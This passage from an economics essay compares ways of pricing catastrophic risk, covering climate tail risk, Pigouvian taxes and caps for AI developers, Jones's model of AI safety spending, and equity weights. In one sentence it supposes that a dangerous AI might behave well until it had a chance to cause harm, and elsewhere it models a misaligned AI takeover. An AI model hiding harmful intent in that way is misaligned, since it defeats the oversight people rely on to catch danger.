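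Robert Pindyck replied in 2011 that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a fat tail no longer guarantees a larger loss than a thin one. Suppose the limit is 10,000. A one-in-a-million chance of reaching it adds 0.01 to the average value of an extra unit. A 5 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of consumption adds 1.25, even without a fat tail. Pindyck therefore argued that the case for strict climate policy depends on how likely very bad outcomes are, and that the shape of the far tail alone can't settle it.

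The infinite price is also the value of a unit that is certain to arrive in every future, including the worst, and nobody can buy such a unit. The theorem leaves out the cost of cutting emissions and the chance that the cuts fail in the futures where people need them most.

In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular formalism. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions.

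These replies avoid the infinite result, but the estimate still depends on λ. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because their probabilities are vague is in effect setting those probabilities to zero, but including them requires a value for the end of civilisation, and the result may depend more on that value than on the climate data. Simulation can also hide the problem, because a model that draws 10,000 random futures has a 90 per cent chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000, even if that outcome accounts for most of the expected loss. Weitzman recommended deliberately sampling the worst cases more often and looking for ways to make them less likely.

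### Several catastrophes at once

Society also faces more than one danger, and large precautions must all be paid for out of the same consumption. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider two disasters that will each halve future consumption unless people pay to prevent them. They set η at 2 and ignore discounting. If only one disaster threatened, society would give up at most 33 per cent of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If the other disaster is still expected, this rises to 40 per cent, because people will be poorer and each dollar saved will matter more. To prevent both, society would give up at most 60 per cent, less than the 80 per cent reached by adding the 40 per cent for each disaster.

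If preventing each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption, society should prevent only one, even though each precaution looks worthwhile on its own, since 35 is less than 40. Welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one, and −4.73 if it prevents both. Paying for the first precaution leaves people so much poorer that paying for the second would reduce their wellbeing by more than preventing the disaster would increase it.

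Starting with the most valuable precaution can be a mistake too. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society would be willing to give up as much as half its consumption to prevent the first of three disasters, and preventing it would cost one-third. Society would give up as much as three-eighths to prevent either of the others, which would cost one-fifth each. If society can prevent only one disaster, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent the other two and not the first.

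Many small precautions can add up to the same problem. Suppose society faces a long list of possible disasters. It would give up 2 per cent of its consumption to prevent any one of them, and preventing each costs 1.5 per cent. If η is 2, it should prevent 17 of them, and if η is 4, only 6. If η is 1, it can apply the usual rule to each disaster separately, paying to prevent it whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

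Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven dangers, but not to AI. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* lists the seven as viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck's results matter for AI policy if slowing AI would cost a large share of world output, because that would change how much society should spend on averting pandemics and climate change. If AI safety cost 0.1 per cent of output and other precautions were similarly cheap, agencies could treat each risk separately with little error.

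### Why the VSL breaks down at large risks

The VSL is the slope of a curve near zero risk, and analysts go wrong when they extend it as a straight line. Take someone who consumes $50,000 a year and has a VSL of $10 million, so that λ is 200. With η at 2 and a wellbeing of zero at death, the largest share of one year's consumption that this person would pay to remove a risk $q$ of dying is

$$\frac{\lambda q}{1+\lambda q}$$

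The same wellbeing formula gives the compensation this person would need before accepting the risk in the first place.

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,300 | $12,500 |
| 0.4% | $40,000 | $22,200 | $204,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $33,300 | No sum is enough |
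| 20% | $2 million | $48,800 | No sum is enough |

At tiny risks the three amounts agree, which is why the VSL works for road safety. At a risk of 0.5 per cent, the straight line reaches a whole year's consumption. If the person can pay out of 40 years of consumption, or $2 million, the straight line still reaches that sum at a risk of 20 per cent. In an example from Weitzman with λ at 1,000, removing a 0.5 per cent risk of a life-ending catastrophe is worth about 83 per cent of consumption, whereas multiplying λ by the risk would give 500 per cent.

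The last column matters for an externality because the people exposed to the risk did not agree to it. The right measure is what they would pay for protection if developers are entitled to create the risk, or the compensation they would need if they are entitled to be free of it. In this example, no sum is enough compensation for a risk above about 0.5 per cent, because extra money adds less and less wellbeing and can't make up for the chance of losing everything. The cut-off depends on the formula, but the gap between the two measures widens as the risk grows under any formula in which extra money matters less to the rich.

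### Five reckless developers

A price per unit of risk has another weakness when several developers could each cause the same total loss. Suppose five developers each run a project with an independent 20 per cent chance of causing extinction. The chance that humanity survives all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the combined risk is 67 per cent.

One developer's marginal contribution is the amount by which the total risk would fall without its project. The other four projects carry a combined risk of 59 per cent, so the fifth adds 8.2 percentage points. A Pigouvian tax would charge each developer for 8.2 points, or 41 points in all. The remaining 26 of the 67 points of total risk go uncharged, because in many of the futures where one developer's project ends humanity, another's would have done so anyway.

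Each developer also owes less when the others are more reckless. A developer with no rivals would pay for its full 20 percentage points of risk. If each of its four rivals carried a 50 per cent risk, the same project would add only 1.25 points to the total risk.

This can leave all five projects running when society would be better off with none. Suppose extinction would cost 100 and each project would gain its developer 10. If all five are running, each developer pays a tax of 8.2, keeps 1.8 and has no reason to stop, while society gains 50 against an expected loss of 67. If none has started, the first developer to consider it faces a tax of 20 for a gain of 10 and stays out. The same tax rule can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on whether the projects are already running.

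If each of the five risks is 1 in 1,000, the problem almost disappears. The combined risk is 0.499 per cent and the five marginal contributions add up to 0.498 per cent, so the charges leave out only about a five-hundredth of the total. A price per unit of AI risk would therefore work best if AI were already fairly safe.

In Martin and Pindyck's examples, a second disaster makes it more valuable to prevent the first, because the disasters leave survivors who are poorer and need each dollar more. Extinction leaves no survivors, so a second cause of extinction instead reduces what people gain by preventing the first.

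### Average costs, caps and targets

Pindyck proposed using an average SCC, the total damage that a large cut in emissions would prevent divided by the number of tonnes cut. For a 2019 paper, he asked experts how likely an extreme loss of output was and how far emissions would have to fall to avoid it. After he removed outliers and kept only the experts most confident in their answers, the average SCC was between $80 and $100 a tonne. Experts may find these questions easier than estimating the harm from a single tonne, and an average SCC is suited to deciding on a whole programme of cuts.

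By the same calculation, each of the five developers would pay for 13.4 points of risk, a fifth of the 67. Each would gain only 10, so all five would stop. But if the projects differed in risk, as training runs do, an average charge would be too high for the safe ones and too low for the dangerous ones.

A government can also limit the quantity directly. In 1974 Weitzman compared taxes with caps when the regulator does not know exactly what cutting back will cost. Suppose the regulator estimates that the first unit of an activity earns firms $100 million and each further unit earns $1 million less, but the true earnings from every unit may be $2 million higher or lower than it estimates. It expects the best level to be 60 units, where one more unit does $40 million of damage. It can cap the activity at 60 units, or it can charge $40 million a unit, and firms will then choose 62 units if earnings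 are higher than estimated or 58 if they are lower.

| How fast marginal damage rises | Cost of error under a cap | Cost of error under a tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million per unit | $1.8 million | $0.02 million |
| $10 million per unit | $0.2 million | $18 million |

When each unit does about the same damage, a tax is better than a cap, because firms can adjust to their true costs and a few extra units do little harm. This is the usual argument for taxing carbon, since one year's emissions barely change the total in the atmosphere. When each additional unit does much more damage than the last, a cap is better because even a small excess does great harm. The case for a cap is overwhelming when damage jumps sharply at a known threshold.

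Target-consistent pricing combines the two. A government chooses a limit on emissions, then estimates the price that would make people meet it at the lowest cost. The calculation does not include the damage from a tonne. In 2009, Britain adopted this approach for judging public policies. Its 2021 values, which match the goal of net zero emissions by 2050, are £241 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and £378 for one emitted in 2050.

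Noah Kaufman and colleagues proposed a version for the United States in 2020. They calculated prices only for the near term, because nobody can predict decades ahead what removing the last emissions will cost. For net zero by 2050, they estimated a price of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030, depending mostly on oil prices and other climate policies. In 2022 Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued that standard models cannot handle extreme risk and deep uncertainty. They wanted governments to set limits on warming first and then use economics to find good ways of staying within them.

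Many economists object that a target only hides the valuation. Joseph Aldy and colleagues defended the SCC in *Science* in 2021, and Budolfson also holds that the best methods for deciding how far to cut emissions still depend on it. Any limit implies a price, even if no one has calculated it. If a government holds the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 but refuses to spend another $500 billion a year to reduce it to 1 in 100,000, it is treating the catastrophe as costing less than about $5.6 quadrillion.

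The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to publish the implied price next to the limit, but it does not show that governments should calculate the price first. When changing λ from 100 to 1,000 can multiply part of the answer by a hundred, officials may find it easier to agree on a limit than on a value for civilisation. The two methods can also give similar results. Bauer and colleagues, who treat carbon dioxide as a risky investment, find that the best policy in the preferred version of their model limits warming to about 1.5 °C, in line with the Paris Agreement.

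### A threshold of unknown position

People may suspect that AI becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold without knowing where that threshold is. Suppose developers have safely reached 100 on some scale of AI ability, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. From there, each further unit up to 200 adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Expected damage rises steadily even though the actual damage would come all at once, so the argument for a tax seems to apply again.

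That result depends on knowing nothing about where in the range the threshold lies. If tests suggested that it probably lay between 140 and 150, the risk per unit would be tiny up to 140 and then jump to around 10 points, which favours a cap. Even with equal odds throughout the range, the risk from the next unit rises as developers move up without crossing the threshold, from 1 point at a level of 100 to 2 points at 150 and 10 points at 190. A regulator would have to keep raising the tax, and would still need to put a value on the catastrophe to set it.

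A hard limit that moves in small steps suits this case best. The regulator would set it at a level that developers have already reached safely, and raise it only when new evidence indicated that the next step would be acceptably safe. Developers could trade permits below the limit, so that those with the most valuable uses went ahead. The permit price would then reflect scarcity rather than an estimate of damage.

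If harm takes time to appear, reaching a level without visible harm is weak evidence that the level is safe. Carbon dioxide goes on warming the oceans for centuries, and a dangerous AI system might behave well until it had a chance to cause harm. The regulator would need to wait and test between steps. It would also need to limit something it could observe. If it capped training compute, it might have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved to stop the risk from rising.

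## What people alive today would pay to reduce AI extinction risk

An analyst can price extinction risk without valuing future generations by treating extinction as another way people alive today might die. US safety regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million. If AI carried a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum can exceed a year's income because it protects decades of life, and people could pay it over many years.

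Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models what people alive today would pay to reduce this risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 per cent. Jones claims only that people make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, not that 4 per cent was the right amount.

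### Jones's decision problem

A typical person in the model has income $y$ and divides it between consumption $c$ and spending on AI safety $x$. A single extinction risk comes due after some years, and those who survive it enjoy the rest of their lives, worth $V$. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the risk that remains after spending $x$, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much wellbeing as it saves. Jones rearranges that condition into

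$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

Here $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and comes to about 180 ($10 million divided by average US consumption of $56,000). Jones guesses that effectiveness is at least 0.01 and assumes a risk of 1 per cent over two decades, so $s$ is at least 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Jones called spending at least that much "likely optimal" in the January 2025 draft, but weakened this to "could be optimal" in the March draft.

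Effectiveness itself changes with the amount spent, so the full model needs a formula for how money reduces risk:

$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi e^{-\alpha x}\right]$$

Without spending, the risk is $\delta_0$. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how fast the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, $\delta_0$ is 1 per cent, φ is a half and η is 2, and the catastrophe would come in ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of GDP in total, which lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point to 0.67 per cent.

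| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk comes due in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

For the last row, Jones adds one generation as large as today's population and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of an average adult today. That triples the loss from extinction, but the amount spent less than doubles, because each additional dollar removes less risk and is a greater sacrifice.

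Optimal spending in the model can also be zero, if even the first dollar removes too little risk to justify spending it. With the other baseline values unchanged, this happens when the risk is below about 0.24 per cent. The tournament's AI experts estimated a 3 per cent risk by 2100, or about 0.4 per cent a decade if spread evenly. At that level, optimal spending is 5.6 per cent of GDP. The superforecasters estimated 0.38 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a decade, for which optimal spending is zero.

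### The baseline and the simulation average

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The risk varied from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent.

The ranges are centred on or near the baseline values, but the average result is about half the baseline result. Justified spending rises less than proportionally with the risk, so varying the risk lowers the average. For example, a risk of zero justifies no spending and a risk of 2 per cent justifies 23.2 per cent. The average of the two is 11.6 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for a risk of 1 per cent.

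| Who counts | Baseline | Average of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 15.8% | 8.1% |
| The same, plus one future generation | 29.5% | 18.4% |

The columns are easy to mix up. The conclusion of the March draft lists some baseline assumptions and then gives optimal spending as more than 8 per cent, although the model gives 15.8 per cent for the full baseline. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports the average over the simulations simply as optimal spending.

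All four figures come from the March 2025 conference draft, and Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the simulation averages. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones claims more modestly that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Jones also places the risk over the next "decade or two" there, rather than the single decade used in the draft. The 1 per cent claim is the safest to cite, though it still depends on Jones's choice of cases.

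### Including the benefits of AI

Jones's 2025 model assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much to spend on making it safe. His 2024 paper, "The AI Dilemma", considers whether to develop it at all. In its thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. According to the summary in Jones's slides, people with an η of 1 would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction, while people with an η of 2 or 3 would accept 2 per cent or less.

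Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, gives a compact version that shows where the difference comes from. Society uses AI for some number of years, and each year brings growth $g$ and an extinction risk $h$. It should stop when

$$\frac{\text{value of a year of life}}{\text{a year's consumption}} = \frac{g}{h}$$

If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent a year, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Lashkari estimates that it is now worth about six. With η at 1, growth takes 40 years to raise that to ten, and the accumulated risk is 33 per cent. With η at 2, it takes four and a half years and the risk is 4.4 per cent. With η at 3, the risk is 2.4 per cent. The last two risks are each slightly above the figure in Jones's slides. A higher η means that extra consumption loses its value faster, so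 people sooner care more about living to enjoy what they have than about getting richer.

Longer lives can reverse that result. Jones finds that people with an η of 3 would accept a 25 per cent extinction risk if AI also halved death rates. Suppose someone with 40 years left to live took a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of immediate death and a 50 per cent chance of living another 80 years. Their life expectancy would still be 40 years. The calculation is the same whether cancer or AI causes the death.

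If AI is coming anyway, its benefits justify a larger safety budget because they make survival more valuable. But if society can still refuse AI, those benefits justify accepting more risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also weighs growth against extinction, but its planner looks after humanity for ever, so the results are not limited to people now alive. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With one, it grows much faster, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and everyone dies at once. The planner is indifferent when

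$$(1-p)\,W_{\text{AI}} = W_0$$

where $p$ is the chance of extinction, $W_{\text{AI}}$ is total welfare with safe AI and $W_0$ is total welfare without a takeover. For growth of 30 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent on wellbeing and η at 1.5, the planner tolerates a risk of 0.28 per cent. (One sentence in *The Economics of p(doom)* misprints this as 0.0028 per cent.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept AI only if humanity lasted at least 196 years after the takeover.

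These low tolerances depend on the neutral consumption level, the subsistence minimum at which the model gives a life zero value. The model's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, the minimum is $1 a year, which is too little to live on. The table repeats the calculation with a minimum of $1,000.

| η | Tolerated risk, minimum of $1 | Tolerated risk, minimum of $1,000 |
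|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 1.2% |

If the minimum is set at $1 and η is above 1, today's incomes already provide almost all the wellbeing possible, so growth can add little more. With a more realistic minimum, the planner at η = 1.5 accepts 32 times as much risk. The warning against building dangerous AI still holds at η = 2, but the exact risk tolerances are a poor guide to what people would accept.

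### Waiting to learn more

Society could also adopt AI slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model how society adopts a transformative technology while learning about its risks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises their result as gradual adoption. Jones explains that delay can be optimal because the harms are irreversible.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and causes an irreversible loss of 300 if it is dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance of danger. Adopting it now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. If waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10 but reveals whether the technology is safe, the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 = 72, so waiting is better even though immediate adoption passes a cost-benefit test.

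The example assumes that society gets the evidence while it waits. If people can learn about AI only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. Gan reports that Joshua Gans found in 2025 that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports a delay for risks that people can study in a laboratory. It is weaker for dangers that appear only when AI is widely used, though a small first release might still reveal some of them.

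### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary US cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they derive a 17 per cent risk of such an event over the next century. This implies that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within the next decade.

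"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" lists precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, by its estimate, reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected total of about 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at a low value of a statistical life of $7 million. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the programme's benefits exceed its costs even if nobody else is counted.

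Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent and their preferred estimate of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is their own judgement, and most of the money would go to defence against pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At their cautious values, that part would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

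Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving future generations out of the calculation. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming could justify severe taxes for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would remove it. A policy based on what living people would pay is easier to sustain, and they argue that it would achieve almost as much. That last claim depends on whether precautions become much less effective once the government has paid for the cheap ones.

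### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

To set a charge, an analyst needs to value a small increase in the risk. An added one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive means 8,200 expected deaths. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, that is a loss of $82 billion. The VSL is unreliable for large risks, but it can be used here because each person's added risk is tiny.

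Using the US figure for everyone overstates what most people could pay. The earlier toy calculation assumed world output of $110 trillion, which is $13,400 a person, or about 16 per cent of US GDP per person. With an income elasticity of 1, the world average VSL is about $1.6 million and the price falls to $13 billion. If world income per person were 30 per cent of the US level, as it might be after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries, the price would be $25 billion.

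| Whose deaths count, and at what value | Expected deaths | Price of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at $10 million | 8,200 | $82 billion |
| Everyone, at a world average scaled to income | 8,200 | $13 billion |
| Americans only, at $10 million | 340 | $3.4 billion |

A US government that counted only its own citizens would therefore ignore about three-quarters of the harm if the value of each life were scaled to income, and 96 per cent if every death counted equally. Countries could solve this problem by sharing the cost of reducing the risk. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

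All these prices assume that extinction is as bad as 8.2 billion separate deaths. Extinction could be worse than that, even without counting future generations, because people may also care whether their families and what they have built survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an evolutionary argument for greater caution about shared risks. When individuals die separately, others can have children and the population continues, but if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to replace them.

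### Evidence from asteroids

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on Jones, compares his valuation with what governments spend on another threat to everyone, asteroid impacts. Since 2015 the United States has developed ways to find and deflect asteroids, and in 2022 a NASA mission changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the ten-year chance of an impact wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that means 4,080 fewer expected deaths, at a cost of about $0.75 million per death avoided. Jones's comparable value per death avoided is $7.5 million, which reflects that the risk in his model occurs after ten years, when people have less life left.

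The calculation probably understates the implied value. About two-fifths of the risk in it comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but it treats a hit on the United States as killing everyone there. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the value to about $1.2 million, still less than a sixth of Jones's figure.

Actual spending is also a poor guide to what people want. In a survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not monitor dangerous asteroids. Governments may spend little because voters cannot judge such small probabilities, or because each country hopes another will pay. Chevalier expects both problems to be worse for AI, because the probability is disputed and a country that restrains its own developers may give others a reason to go faster. At $0.75 million for each American life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would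 be valued at only $255 million.

Covid-19 is a weaker precedent than Jones suggests because people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. Money that one country spends on preventing extinction protects everyone equally, so people's willingness to pay for protection from Covid-19 does not establish that they would pay to reduce extinction risk.

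### What the money would buy

No one has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety spending removes. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of a year's US GDP, would cut the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to cut the risk from the three dangers they consider by at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. Gan models a period of rapid progress in which customers give up 11.5 per cent of their AI services so that developers can use the computing power for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. Gan says these numbers follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts, and the same caution applies to the other two estimates.

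Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from slower AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. US investment in AI was then about 1 per cent of GDP, so under Jones's baseline the country would spend almost 16 times as much on safety as it was investing in AI. It is hard to see how researchers could use that much money. Much of the cost might instead be the income people forgo when developers slow down. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that slowing AI sharply is the only known way to deal with the risk from a superintelligence, and that society won't do it because AI is too valuable.

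This objection is stronger against spending 15.8 per cent of GDP than against a smaller programme. In the August slides, Jones says $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Even that programme would need evidence that the money reduces the risk. Lashkari also asks whether a planner who doesn't trust any single probability should prepare for the worst plausible one. Preparing for the worst could support a large programme without an agreed forecast, but someone would still have to decide which probabilities are plausible.

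### Why a safety budget is not a charge on developers

Jones's model shows how much society should spend to reduce a given risk. It has no variable for the amount of AI that developers build, so it cannot show how much damage one more chip or training run would do. Jones recognises the gap and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

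Suppose a government wants $100 billion a year for safety and developers spend $500 billion a year on chips. A 20 per cent tax on chips would raise the money. If sales doubled, 10 per cent would be enough, even though the additional chips might make AI more dangerous. A Pigouvian tax would equal the marginal damage from a chip, regardless of the safety budget. Its revenue could be far above or below the right budget, and would be zero if the tax stopped developers from buying chips altogether.

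To set the tax, an analyst would multiply the price of a one-in-a-million risk by the extra risk from each unit. The earlier rough division of the superforecasters' estimate put the average risk from a large training run at 0.0038 per cent, or 38 in a million. At $82 billion for each one-in-a-million, the charge would be $3.1 trillion per run. If all training until 2100 uses a thousand times as much computing as that division assumed, the charge falls to $3.1 billion. A developer might pay $3.1 billion but could not pay $3.1 trillion, so whether the tax works as a price or as a ban depends on the estimate of marginal risk.

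Even if a regulator estimates the damage correctly, a tax may not work well when developers disagree about the danger. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2023) study AI regulation, and Gan summarises one of their results as showing that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about the risk differ. For example, suppose two developers each run a project with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the developer $10 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The expected damage to outsiders is $500 million, so a regulator charges each developer that amount.

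The first developer knows the true risk and adds its own expected loss of $100 million to the $500 million tax, so it acts on the full expected cost of $600 million. The second believes the risk is one in 10,000, so it adds only $1 million and acts on a cost of $501 million. A higher tax would correct the second developer's decision but overcharge the first. The regulator would need to charge the second developer more for the same risk, or set safety requirements that don't depend on what either developer believes.

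## Gradual unequal harm compared with a single total loss

Economists built the SCC for damage that accumulates over decades and leaves survivors. Farmers in a warming district lose a little more of their harvest each decade. Some change crops or move, other countries can send money, and each hot summer gives researchers better data for the next estimate. The damage is also very uneven. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) calculated an SCC for each country and found that it tends to be higher in hot, poor regions such as South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, while some cold northern countries gain from warming.

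An ordinary SCC adds up these losses dollar for dollar, so a $300 loss counts the same for a farmer with an income of $1,000 as for an American with an income of $60,000.

### Equity weights

Equity weights correct for the difference in income by multiplying each loss by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_{\text{ref}}}{y_i}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $y_i$ is the income of the person or country that bears the loss and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference income, at which a dollar counts as exactly one dollar. The power η is the same number as in the Ramsey rule and sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

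Suppose one tonne of carbon dioxide does $20 of damage in a rich country, where the average income is $60,000, and $10 in a poor one, where it is $6,000.

| η | Value of a poor-country dollar in rich-country dollars | Damage, rich country as reference | Damage, poor country as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | $30 | $30 |
| 1 | 10 | $120 | $12 |
| 1.4 | 25 | $271 | $10.80 |
| 2 | 100 | $1,020 | $10.20 |

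The last two columns lead to the same decision, though they appear to conflict, provided the analyst weights costs as well as damage. If η is 1 and the rich country can avoid the tonne for $100, the cut costs $100 and prevents $120 of damage in rich-country dollars, or $10 and $12 in poor-country dollars. If the poor country has to pay the $100, the cost counts as $1,000 in rich-country dollars and the cut is no longer worthwhile.

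Weights can turn a benefit into a cost, as Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol note in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*. If the rich country gained $20 from the tonne and the poor country lost $10, the plain sum would be a gain of $10. With η at 1 and the rich country as reference, the weighted sum would be a loss of $80.

The growth term in the Ramsey rule is itself an equity weight between generations. At 2 per cent growth, people in the poor country would need about 115 years to reach the rich country's present income, so in 2100 they would still be poorer than the people now deciding whether to cut emissions. Ordinary discounting does not adjust for this gap. It gives less weight to damage to them in 2100 because they will be richer than their grandparents.

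### How much weighting raises the SCC

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, allowed agencies to use equity weights and suggested an η of 1.4. At that value, a group with half the median US income gets a weight of 2.64. *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to whole countries in the GIVE model, with US income as the reference. The SCC rose nearly eightfold. The increase was about 4 to 10 times for η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25 times when η was 2. The effect is large because over 90 per cent of the world's people have incomes below the US median, so almost every adjustment is upwards.

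The weighted SCC was about $400 a tonne with a pure rate of time preference of 1.5 per cent and more than $1,300 with a rate of 0.1 per cent. The factor of 8 comes from comparing runs with the same η and time preference, so it does not apply directly to EPA's $190.

Prest and colleagues' weights do not account for inequality within countries, and including it would probably raise the figure further. Prest and colleagues also point out that the rules gave agencies almost no guidance on when to use weights. A bigger dispute is over whether a government should ignore damage to foreigners, count it dollar for dollar, or weight it. Moving from one option to the next can change the SCC by about a factor of ten.

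In favour of weighting, Prest and colleagues note that the winners from a policy rarely compensate the losers. Critics can reply that weights justify far more than climate policy. In the two-country example with η at 1, spending $100 to avoid the tonne produces a benefit of $120, but giving the poor country $100 in cash produces one of $1,000, so an official who believed in the weights would send the cash. A regulator usually can't do that and must choose between a carbon rule and no rule, so the reply doesn't defeat weighting. It does show that a government using weights only for carbon applies a standard it follows nowhere else in its budget.

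### The two kinds of harm side by side

| | Gradual, unequal harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Some groups much more than others, and some people gain | Everyone |
| When it shows | Over years, while much of it is still avoidable | Possibly not until it is too late |
| Compensation | Possible for lost income, though often unpaid | Impossible afterwards |
| Insurance | Works when losses strike people separately | Nobody is left to pay or to claim |
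| Correction from experience | Slow but possible | Only from indirect evidence beforehand |
| Discounting | Lower present value if the losers will be richer | No reduction for growth, only for time preference and other hazards |
| Equity weights | Can multiply the damage several times | No role if every life counts equally |

The weighted cost of a gradual harm depends on who bears it. In the two-country example with η at 1, moving a $10 loss from the rich country to the poor one raises its weighted cost from $10 to $100. Extinction can't be shifted between countries in this way, because everyone loses the rest of their life. Valuing lives unequally can still distort the total. The price of a one-in-a-million extinction risk fell from $82 billion to $13 billion when the value of each death was scaled to income, although the same people would die. Equity weights with η at 1 and US income as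 the reference exactly undo that scaling and return the price to $82 billion. With η at 1.4, the weights overcorrect, and a death in a country with a tenth of US income counts as much as 2.5 American deaths.

The gains from taking the risk remain unequal. A developer's shareholders and a farmer in Malawi may face the same chance of extinction, but the shareholders receive most of the profit.

Thermometers recorded warming long before most of the damage occurred, and payroll records can show a fall in hiring within months. An AI system that ends humanity might give no comparable warning.

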